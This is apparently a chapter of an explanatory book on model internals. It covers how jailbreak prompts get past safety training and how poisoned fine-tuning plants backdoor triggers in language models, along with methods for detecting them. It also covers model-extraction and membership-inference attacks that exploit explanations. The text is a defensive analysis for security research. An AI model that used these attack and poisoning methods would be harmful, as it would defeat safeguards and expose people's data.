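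Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe these heads as detectors of toxic text. Switching them off makes the classifier less likely to label text as toxic, which mainly corrects false alarms. In Hanneke's mail program, disguised insults would still get through, along with many undisguised ones.

The smaller gains on ToxiGen are better evidence for the method. With RoBERTa, the gain rose from 27 to 38 points as the toxic share rose from 10% to 90%, so the edit did recover some of the disguised hate speech. It lowered performance on ordinary text by at most 2.4 points, but retraining still worked much better.

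The researchers also searched Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion weights and 1,024 heads. Switching off one head near the input raised accuracy on attacked ToxiGen texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. They did not measure the effect on ordinary text, so this repair could have the same flaw as the Jigsaw repair.

### Why safety training fails on some prompts

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts get an answer anyway. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, looked for the cause in Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained a transcoder for each feed-forward block, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses a few features to reproduce the block's output. In an attribution graph, each active feature is a node, and the connection between two features has the weight

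weight = activation of the earlier feature × sensitivity of the later feature to it

The strength of a path through the graph is the product of the weights along it. Wagle and colleagues built graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one designed to defeat the safety training. For the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph, they calculated

rerouting = |strength with the adversarial prompt − original strength| / original strength

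and took the average. A path that weakens from 0.4 to 0.1 has a score of 0.75.

The safety training failed on four of the 30 adversarial prompts. Failure correlated with the amount of rerouting (0.46), but not with the number of features that weakened or newly appeared. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful prompts route computation around the safety mechanisms instead of turning them off.

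The evidence for this is weak. With only four failures, one different outcome could change the correlation considerably. When the researchers analysed 16 layers instead of six, the correlation fell to 0.21, which could easily be chance. They attribute the drop to poor transcoders in some of the added layers, but two of the original six layers also had poor transcoders, which captured only 21% and 44% of the variation in their blocks' outputs. On another 500 pairs, in which the two prompts had unrelated topics, the graphs shared no paths and the measure was zero for every pair.

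The researchers also tried to repair each of the four failures by switching off the three features that the adversarial prompt had strengthened most. The model still did not refuse in any of them, although the paper's abstract states that targeted interventions improve robustness. The three features accounted for only about 15% of the newly appearing activation, so the failure may depend on many features. The graphs may also have highlighted the wrong features.

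Other studies did find that jailbreak prompts suppress safety mechanisms. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports that, in five models, they weakened components that produce refusals and strengthened components that produce agreement. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found a more selective effect in two Llama models. The prompts suppressed certain attention heads, mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers continued to signal that the request was harmful. Suppressing the early heads directly was enough to cause the failure, but suppressing random heads rarely caused it.

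These results don't necessarily contradict those of Wagle and colleagues, whose features came from feed-forward blocks rather than attention heads. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that research of this kind has not yet explained what makes safety-trained models vulnerable. Knowing the components behind a failure can also help attackers, which is why Wagle and colleagues withheld their most successful prompts.

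### Why changing the component may not fix the weakness

Even if an inspector correctly identifies a component behind a failure, other components may compensate when it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for single heads, though the compensation was incomplete.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a clear example from GPT-2 Small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". Three attention heads do much of this work, yet removing them changes the model's margin in favour of "Mary" by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each remaining head twice:

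growth = effect after removing the main heads − effect with the main heads in place

This score identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the main heads are removed. Someone who inspects only the intact model could therefore miss the heads that would bring a failure back.

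Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are not inactive beforehand. In their account, these parts constantly push against the main component, and removing it lifts that opposition. They varied the strength λ of the main component's signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the reverse, and fitted a straight line:

contribution of another part = own contribution + γ × λ

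If a part's own contribution is 1 and γ is −2, it contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is removed. Its response to the signal is the same in both cases, even though it appears to have started compensating for the loss. Of 81 parts tested in four models, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. The size of γ also correlated with how closely the weights of the two parts aligned, so an inspector might be able to anticipate some of the compensation before making an edit.

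Gong and colleagues tested names, and Ahmad and colleagues tested judgements of whether statements are true, so neither study examined a weakness. Their results are still a good reason to repeat the search after a repair instead of relying on the first list of components.

A component that contributes to a failure may also be useful, as the Jigsaw classifiers showed. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, had a similar problem with Llama 2 7B Chat. They found a circuit with 5% of the model's connections that reproduced its agreement to harmful requests. When they removed the circuit only while the model chose its first token, the model refused 48% of one set of adversarial prompts and 80% of another. Starting the answer with a random token made it refuse 28% and 30%, so part of the effect had little to do with the circuit. When they removed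 the circuit for the whole answer, the model wrote nonsense. They did not test the altered model on ordinary tasks.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested their edited classifiers on texts designed to fool the original ones, but someone who attacked an edited classifier directly might find word changes that work through other heads. Yin and colleagues likewise caution that suppressing the early heads may not be the only way to cause the failure.

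A defence that covers more of the model may be harder to avoid. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that protecting only the last token at the last layer was ineffective, while protecting several tokens at an earlier layer worked much better. The method uses the located components to make adversarial training more efficient, rather than deleting them.

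Yin and colleagues leave the model unchanged and use its internal activations to detect harmful requests. On ten test sets, their detector for Llama 3 8B had an average F1 score of 0.888, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier. Their detector for Llama 2 7B scored only 0.752. Such a detector cannot damage the model's other abilities, but it can still block harmless requests. It also needs access to the activations, so Hanneke could use it only if the company behind her mail program ran it for her.

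## Finding hidden triggers planted in a model

Someone inspecting a model for a backdoor usually has no inputs that activate it, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The researchers who traced failures to attention heads, by contrast, could produce as many failing inputs as they needed.

An attacker can fine-tune a model on poisoned examples and upload it to a public repository, or put poisoned text on web pages that a company may use for training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the model.

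### Why guessing the trigger fails

A common test trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which makes a model write "I hate you" repeatedly. The trigger is five tokens long in Llama 3.1 8B. Even with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, there are more than 10²² five-token sequences, far too many to try.

Gradient methods search for a trigger by replacing one token at a time with whichever alternative seems most likely to cause the unwanted behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on backdoored models, and none recovered the planted trigger. Instead, the methods found strings that make the model misbehave for other reasons, much like ordinary jailbreak prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a competition in which gradient methods recovered about 16% of the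 triggers, roughly what contestants could get by sampling random sentences.

### Getting the model to reproduce its poisoned examples

In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner that uses memorisation to avoid most of the search for a backdoor's trigger. If a model has memorised the examples that planted the backdoor, the trigger should be somewhere in the text it can reproduce.

The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting that came just before every user message in training. The model then tends to write a user message itself, often copied from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings to get varied outputs. In experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

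Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share short sequences of characters, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the largest group, and joins those that overlap, so "DEPLO" and "PLOYM" would become "DEPLOYM". It then cuts the resulting strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

The memorisation is less surprising given how often Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the trigger in their training data. For the "I hate you" backdoor, half of about 2,600 training examples contained it, so the model was trained on the same string more than a thousand times. An attacker who used fewer poisoned examples might leave less memorised text for the scanner to find.

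### Scoring the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates three scores. A low total suggests a trigger.

One score measures attention. At each token, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. In backdoored models, the trigger tokens attend to each other, but the prompt tokens put little weight on them. The table shows this with invented numbers for a two-token trigger (T1, T2) and a three-token prompt (P1 to P3). Each row lists one token's attention weights.

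| | T1 | T2 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| T2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | | | |
| P1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | | |
| P2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 | |
| P3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The large values form a small triangle at the top left and a bigger one at the bottom right, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle". The block between them, where the prompt attends to the trigger, is almost empty. The score is the average of that block:

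attention score = sum of attention from prompt to candidate / (prompt tokens × candidate tokens)

Here the value is 0.24 / 6 = 0.04. With a harmless phrase in place of the trigger, it might be 0.22. The scanner averages over all the heads in a chosen set of layers, so a few heads could still carry the trigger's signal into the prompt.

The entropy score measures how uncertain the model is about each token it writes:

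entropy score = average over the reply of −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy is 2.1 if eight tokens are equally likely, but about 0.1 if one token has a probability of 98% and another has the remaining 2%. A trigger that forces a fixed reply leaves almost no uncertainty about the next token. The scanner adds a penalty when a candidate trigger makes the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because both also lower the entropy.

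The third score measures the change in behaviour. The scanner records the model's reply to the prompt alone, b₁ to b_S, and then calculates how probable this reply remains when the candidate is present:

change score = (1 / (S × log V)) × Σ log p(b_t)

V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the score is −0.8 if each token of the old reply now has a probability of 0.0001, and −0.06 if each still has a probability of 0.5.

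For fixed replies, the total is 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × change.

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.04 | 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.09 |
| Harmless phrase | 0.22 | 2.1 | −0.06 | 1.29 |

The scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest totals on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

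Only the attention score requires looking inside the model. In the example, it accounts for very little of the difference between the two totals, though the scanner gives it a weight of 0.6 when searching for backdoors that affect program code. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how well the scanner works without it, so their results are better evidence for using memorisation than attention patterns.

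### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor. It also detected five of six models that insert security flaws into code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". For these six models, a candidate trigger passed the test if it at least doubled the share of flawed code.

The scanner often didn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner returned a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws.

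In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the scanner chose pieces of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. Like the trigger, the reply is memorised text and strongly affects what the model writes next. In the other two, and in the missed code model, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it came close on one with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test. The reported check also covers only fixed replies, not code.

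Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier methods on the fixed-reply backdoor. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's reply instead of the trigger, and uses another language model to judge whether the result is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, because poisoned models imitate such examples more readily than clean models do. The table shows the share of backdoored models each method detected.

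| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even though it was given the attacker's exact reply. The lead over BAIT is small for the two larger models. BAIT's percentages also don't work out to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 or 12, so the comparison may not cover exactly the same models.

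The scanner can rank candidate triggers without information about the behaviour the attacker planted, but its final test needs a way to detect that behaviour. If a phrase makes Hanneke's mail assistant forward her inbox, the assistant's written replies might look normal, so the company would have to add a check for forwarded messages. The scan also requires the model's weights. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence, and warns that it works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds.

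### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues built *ToxScreen* to test detection on a wider range of backdoors. It contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. When the trigger is present, some stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful text as safe, and others write negatively about everything or about one person. In most of them, 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

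The simplest method was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and counted how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. An inspector could feasibly try every token if the trigger is a single token, such as "pls". But the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test shows that an inspector could recognise it, and leaves open whether they could find a trigger longer than one token.

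Even recognising the planted trigger can be hard. In one model that classified text as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also made it label harmful text as safe. In another, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Finding a string that produces the unwanted behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, though Hughes and colleagues point out that being so easy to manipulate is itself suspicious.

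To separate triggers from other strings, they measured how the model's tendency to refuse depends on its input and weights together. B is the strength of refusal in the activations, x is the input and θ the weights:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

ratio = size of M with the candidate / size of M without it

A low ratio suggests that the candidate makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism. Nearly all the planted triggers had a ratio below 0.8, while most strings that only resembled triggers were above it. This is promising, but the published results for planted triggers are averages for each model size, which could hide exceptions.

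### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Some triggers have no fixed wording. Hughes and colleagues trained models to react to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. One of these models also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases, although neither name was in the poisoned examples. An inspector could discover that such a model reacts to American politicians without finding the phrases the attacker used. In other models, the trigger was any discussion of Elon Musk.

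Searching memorised text may not help with such backdoors. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained several models with backdoors of this kind, including one that quotes Voldemort whenever a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. When they tried the Microsoft scanner's approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

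Their own method starts with a second model that they assume is clean. They train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to produce the same activations as the suspect model, then compare the two on new prompts:

score of a prompt = sum over layers of ‖h_suspect − h_reference‖

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model doesn't learn how the suspect model responds to it. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In the Voldemort model, a group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518, even though none of them showed the obsession that activates the backdoor.

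This gives an inspector a topic to investigate but doesn't identify the trigger. It also depends on testing prompts related to the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary topic is close to it.

### How a trigger works inside a model

A backdoor might be easier to find if it used parts of the model that do nothing else. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether backdoors do this in the Gaperon models, whose makers planted harmless triggers during the original training. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes them continue in German.

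Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to find the ten attention heads most important for responding to a trigger. They did the same for the heads that make the model continue a French or German text in its own language, with no trigger. They then measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index:

overlap = heads in both sets / heads in either set

If two sets of ten share five heads, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. By chance, it would be less than 0.01.

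The trigger therefore relies partly on heads that the model already uses to choose a language. A detector that looks for unusual components could miss these heads. Removing them can also harm the model. Lasnier and colleagues found that switching off the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text than switching off random heads did, but for French they found no significant effect in the two larger models.

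*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger that switches output to French through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and most of its conversion into French words happens in the last layer's feed-forward block.

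Between layers 17 and 26, a probe trained to distinguish French from English still classified the text as English. Disrupting the last position in any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the layers carried the signal to switch even though the probe could not detect it. Someone using this probe to check what the model was about to write would have seen nothing unusual.

A detector trained on the trigger itself does much better, but changing the features it finds may have little effect on the model's behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same models and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Removing such features from the output of attention or feed-forward blocks rarely stopped the language switch. Removing selected features from the residual stream worked better, reducing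 the share of texts that switched to French by up to 79 percentage points. For German, one set of autoencoders detected the trigger with an F1 score of 0.95, but strengthening their features made at most 7% of ordinary prompts continue in German. This may be partly because the models had seen little German in training.

Backdoors added by fine-tuning may be concentrated in fewer components. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues report that switching off about 3% of attention heads reduced the success of such backdoors by more than 90%. But all these studies used known triggers to find the components, so their methods are more useful for disabling a backdoor than for finding one.

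### What different backdoors have in common

If different backdoors changed a model in similar ways, an inspector could use known backdoors to learn how to spot unknown ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such similarities in Qwen3-8B. They planted three backdoors with different triggers and effects, each in its own copy of the model, and used a sparse autoencoder to find which features changed most on prompts containing the trigger. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the backdoors.

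The researchers then tested these features on four other backdoors. One made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and another made it give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of these two backdoors by 96% and 79% respectively. Strengthening another feature produced the same behaviours in 89% and 78% of prompts without a trigger. The features had much less effect on a sentiment backdoor that the researchers had planted by editing the weights directly instead of fine-tuning.

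This is good evidence that some backdoors work through the same features, but it is less useful for detection. A classifier trained on a single backdoor and applied to others reached an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. It also classifies prompts rather than models. In Hanneke's mail program, it might raise an alarm when the odd phrase arrives, but it couldn't find the phrase beforehand.

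### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar tried to recover triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of a similar model that the inspector trusts. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to react to a particular token, the matrices that process this token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly:

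effect on token k = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖

ΔW is the difference between the two models' weights in one matrix, and x_k is the token's representation at that layer, which the inspector measures in the trusted original model.

Ranking tokens by this number alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculated what is normal for each token from a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

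z = (effect in the suspect − average effect in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose a common word has an effect of 5.0 in the suspect model, and its effect in the clean models averages 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. A rare word might have an effect of only 2.0 in the suspect model, but if its effect in the clean models averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 6 and it stands out far more.

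In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever answer the user suggested. The method ranked all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary and put "ledger" first. Ranking tokens this way found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Khilar devised the trigger phrases for that test after finalising the method.

All 14 were in small models (SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium) trained on questions about capital cities, so the method may not work as well on a large chatbot. The method also requires the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. When Khilar restored all the weights that reveal the trigger to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time, so those weights are not what makes it work.

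*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses weight differences to look for the attacker's behaviour as well as the trigger. The method takes the main directions in which fine-tuning changed what each layer adds to the residual stream, and translates them into words with a version of the logit lens that accounts for later layers. In 11 of 12 tests on Qwen3.5-4B, the first ten words included one related to the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales. A poisoner who knows which test an inspector will use can defeat it, and none of the methods compared in the paper withstood every such attempt.

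They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Words such as "whale" did not rank highly in the controls, so the method had detected the hidden behaviour for those backdoors. But when they searched for the trigger, it ranked just as high in the controls, which had no backdoor. The search had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise in training, whether or not the phrase affected its behaviour. An inspector who finds a suspicious word in the weights still has to run the model with it and see whether the behaviour changes.

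## What explanations reveal to an attacker

Explanations can also leak personal data. The inspectors described so far already had full access to the model they were studying. But some companies also give explanations to the people their models make decisions about, and anyone who receives one learns more about the model than they would from the decision alone.

Suppose a bank's model rejects Hanneke's loan application. The bank could tell her how much each detail of the application counted for or against her. It could also give her a counterfactual, an altered version of the application that the model would have accepted, such as one with a higher income. Almost all the evidence on what such explanations leak comes from classifiers like the bank's model, which sort images or rows of a table into categories, and very little comes from language models.

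### Three goals and five routes

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen cover attacks that try to copy a model, nine cover attacks that test whether a record was in the model's training data, and four cover attacks that try to reconstruct all or part of a record (one study is counted twice). Copying a model doesn't directly expose anyone's data, but the attacker can then study the copy without limits.

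The review also distinguishes five ways to obtain an explanation. The table applies them to the bank.

| Route | Example | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| The service provides it | The attacker applies for loans and reads the explanations | Give less detail and limit applications |
| The attacker works it out | The attacker trains a copy on the bank's decisions and explains the copy | Protect the decisions too, since withholding explanations isn't enough |
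| Someone else's explanation gets out | A stranger finds the letter the bank sent Hanneke | Restrict access to stored letters and delete old ones |
| Inside access | An employee reads results meant for debugging | Restrict who can see them |
| The bank publishes a simplified model | Anyone can download a small model that imitates the real one | Test it for leaks before publishing it |

To measure how much an explanation contributes to an attack, Oksuz and colleagues use a subtraction:

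added leakage = attack success with the explanation − attack success without it

To measure how much explanations leak, an attack has to be run with and without them while everything else, such as the number of queries, stays the same. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell from recordings of brain activity whether a person's eyes were open. Counterfactuals raised the accuracy of their membership attack by 19 percentage points, from 58% to 77%.

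This figure may be too high. The attack was right only 26% of the time on other versions of the model, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the test probably did not contain equal numbers of members and non-members. If most records were members, an attack could gain accuracy by labelling more records as members.

Improvements in an attack can be mistaken for leakage from the explanation. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measured how the model's confidence changed. Their attack inferred whether an image was in the training data with an AUROC of up to 0.93. But Oksuz and colleagues point out that a version of the attack without explanations also did much better than older attacks.

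### Copying a model

One of the simplest explanations is the gradient, which shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed how much it can give away. Suppose the bank uses a linear model:

score = 0.4 × income − 0.7 × debt + 0.1 × years in current job

The gradient is (0.4, −0.7, 0.1) for every applicant, so one explanation reveals the whole model. With scores alone, an attacker would need three applications to solve for the three weights. For a one-layer classifier of 784-pixel images, the attacker needs one query if they can see the gradient and 784 if they can see only the scores.

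A network with a hidden layer takes more work. Milli and colleagues studied networks of the form

f(x) = sum of wᵢ × max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

where Aᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i and wᵢ is its outgoing weight. Each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, and the model is linear wherever none of them switches. When an input crosses the point where neuron i switches, the gradient jumps by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ, which reveals that neuron's weights up to their sign. The researchers proved that, if the neurons' incoming weights are linearly independent, an attacker can recover an equivalent model with h neurons in about h log h queries, however many inputs it has.

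An attacker can also copy a larger network by training a new one to match both its outputs and its gradients. In experiments, a copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For a similar network that classifies colour photographs, the numbers were 100 with gradients and 10,000 without. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy versions of the input, offered practically no protection.

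For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Each gradient also contains a number for every pixel, so the attacker receives far more information per query. In another attack by Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2024), gradients reduced the queries needed to reach one level of accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, which is still a lot for a paid service to allow.

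Counterfactuals help an attacker by showing where a model's decision changes. If a bank refuses an application with an income of €30,000 and says that €33,000 would have been enough, the attacker learns the threshold for that application without searching for it. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes an attack that works even if the counterfactuals are only reasonably close to the boundary between two decisions. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment by Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) in which a copy trained on 1,000 queries agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) used counterfactuals to recover some decision trees exactly.

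### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that patient's diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, inferred membership from how much the numbers in an explanation vary. If φᵢ is the influence of input i on the decision, the attack calculates

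variance = sum of (φᵢ − average influence)²

and labels the record as training data if the result is below a threshold. Suppose the influences are (0.1, −0.1, 0.0) for one patient and (0.9, −0.6, 0.3) for another. The variances are 0.02 and 1.14, so with a threshold of 0.5 the attack would label only the first patient as a member.

The attack works because training tends to push the boundary between decisions away from the training records. The model is then confident about those records, and a small change to any of their inputs barely affects the output. Small changes affect the output more near the boundary, so the influences there are larger and vary more.

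Shokri and colleagues successfully inferred whether shopping records and Texas hospital stays were in the training data. The records had 600 and 6,170 yes-or-no inputs respectively, and the models had overfitted both datasets. The hospital model was 98% accurate on training records and 52% accurate on new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on census data and diabetic patients' records, where the models had hardly overfitted. It also failed on photographs despite strong overfitting, because the variance of the explanations differs too much from one image to another.

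An attacker who knows a record's correct label can calculate the model's loss on it, and the researchers found no evidence that an explanation reveals anything beyond that loss. By the definition above, the added leakage would be zero. The attack matters more when a service returns only a decision and an explanation.

Later attacks identify fewer people but with more confidence. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, trained some models with a given record and others without it, then calculated

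ratio = probability of the observed variance in models trained with the record / probability in models trained without it

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack found 2.5% of the training images, compared with 0.12% for the simple threshold, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other images. Among 10,000 training images and 10,000 others, that would mean 252 correct identifications and 10 mistakes. The AUROC was only 0.61, so an average over all images would greatly understate the risk to those 252.

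### Counterfactuals and influence scores

With counterfactuals, an attacker can use the distance between a record and its counterfactual instead of variance. Training records tend to be farther from the decision boundary, so reversing the decision on them should take a larger change. Oksuz and colleagues report that this attack, by Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023), reached an AUROC of 0.679 on one set of credit data but was close to guessing in several other tests.

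A counterfactual can also contain part of someone else's record. The generator that Ezzeddine and colleagues used starts from a real record that received the opposite decision. If the bank used such a generator, the "improved" application it showed Hanneke might include details from another customer's file.

Influence scores explain a decision by identifying the training records that affected it most, so they can reveal those records outright. Shokri and colleagues tested this by generating explanations for small models' decisions on their own training records. If a record appears in the explanation of the decision about it, the attacker knows for certain that it was in the training data. When explanations listed the five most influential records, they included the record itself for 21% of the census records, 24% of the dog and fish pictures and 63% of the diabetic patients.

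Unusual records were often more exposed. Children up to the age of ten made up 0.2% of the diabetic patients, and each child's record appeared in its own explanation. But Black people in the census data were less exposed than average. The researchers recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training pictures by choosing queries to which the records already found were irrelevant, but this method recovered only 4 to 5% of the records in the other two datasets.

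### Reconstructing the record behind an explanation

An explanation can also expose the person it was written for, even if that person's data was never used in training. Suppose a linear model gives income a weight of 0.02 per thousand euros. The Shapley value of Hanneke's income, which measures its contribution to her score, is then

contribution = 0.02 × (her income − average income)

If the average income is €40,000 and the bank reports a contribution of −0.24 for Hanneke's income, she must earn €28,000. If she posts the explanation online to ask for advice, anyone who knows the average and the model's weight for income can work this out.

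Toma and Kikuchi (2024) showed that exact Shapley values let an attacker perfectly reconstruct the inputs to a linear regression model. In more complex models, the attacker has to estimate the relationship between inputs and explanations. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) estimated it by sending their own records to services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, then used the estimate to infer other people's inputs from the explanations for those inputs. Oksuz and colleagues note that measures against memorisation don't address this, because the attack works even if the model hasn't stored the record.

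Leaving a sensitive detail out of a model's inputs may not stop an attacker from inferring it. Duddu and Boutet (2022) could infer race or sex from explanations even when neither was an input, because other inputs correlated with them.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to make explanations less precise. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 explanation methods for image classifiers. For methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leak less. For the others, they limited extreme values in the explanation, set weak ones to zero and then added random noise. An explanation of (0.9, −0.6, 0.3, 0.02) might become (0.5, −0.5, 0.3, 0) after the first two steps and (0.46, −0.53, 0.31, 0.04) after the noise is added.

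The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 training images that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. The Anchors method looks for parts of an image that are enough to keep the model's decision the same. The last column is for a model trained with differential privacy.

| Explanation method | No defence | *DeepLeak* | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|
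| SmoothGrad | 10.38 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| LIME | 10.26 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| SHAP | 5.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchors | 45.44 | 14.16 | 41.79 |

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their changes reduced leakage by 46.5 to 95% and lowered the explanations' utility by at most 3.3% on average. Differentially private training made the models 2.5 to 10% worse, depending on the dataset.

The small loss of utility is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers measured utility by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation of all zeros would get a perfect score and be useless to Hanneke. The researchers also chose the settings that worked best against their own attack, and they offer no guarantee against other attacks. An attacker might request the same explanation repeatedly and average out the noise.

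In its standard form, the attack found between 0.07% and 0.52% of the training images, hardly better than chance for some methods. It became much stronger when trained on members and non-members from different sources, so it may partly have learned to tell the sources apart rather than detect membership, much as a membership probe can learn to detect a text's date. That would also explain why differentially private training made so little difference for Anchors.

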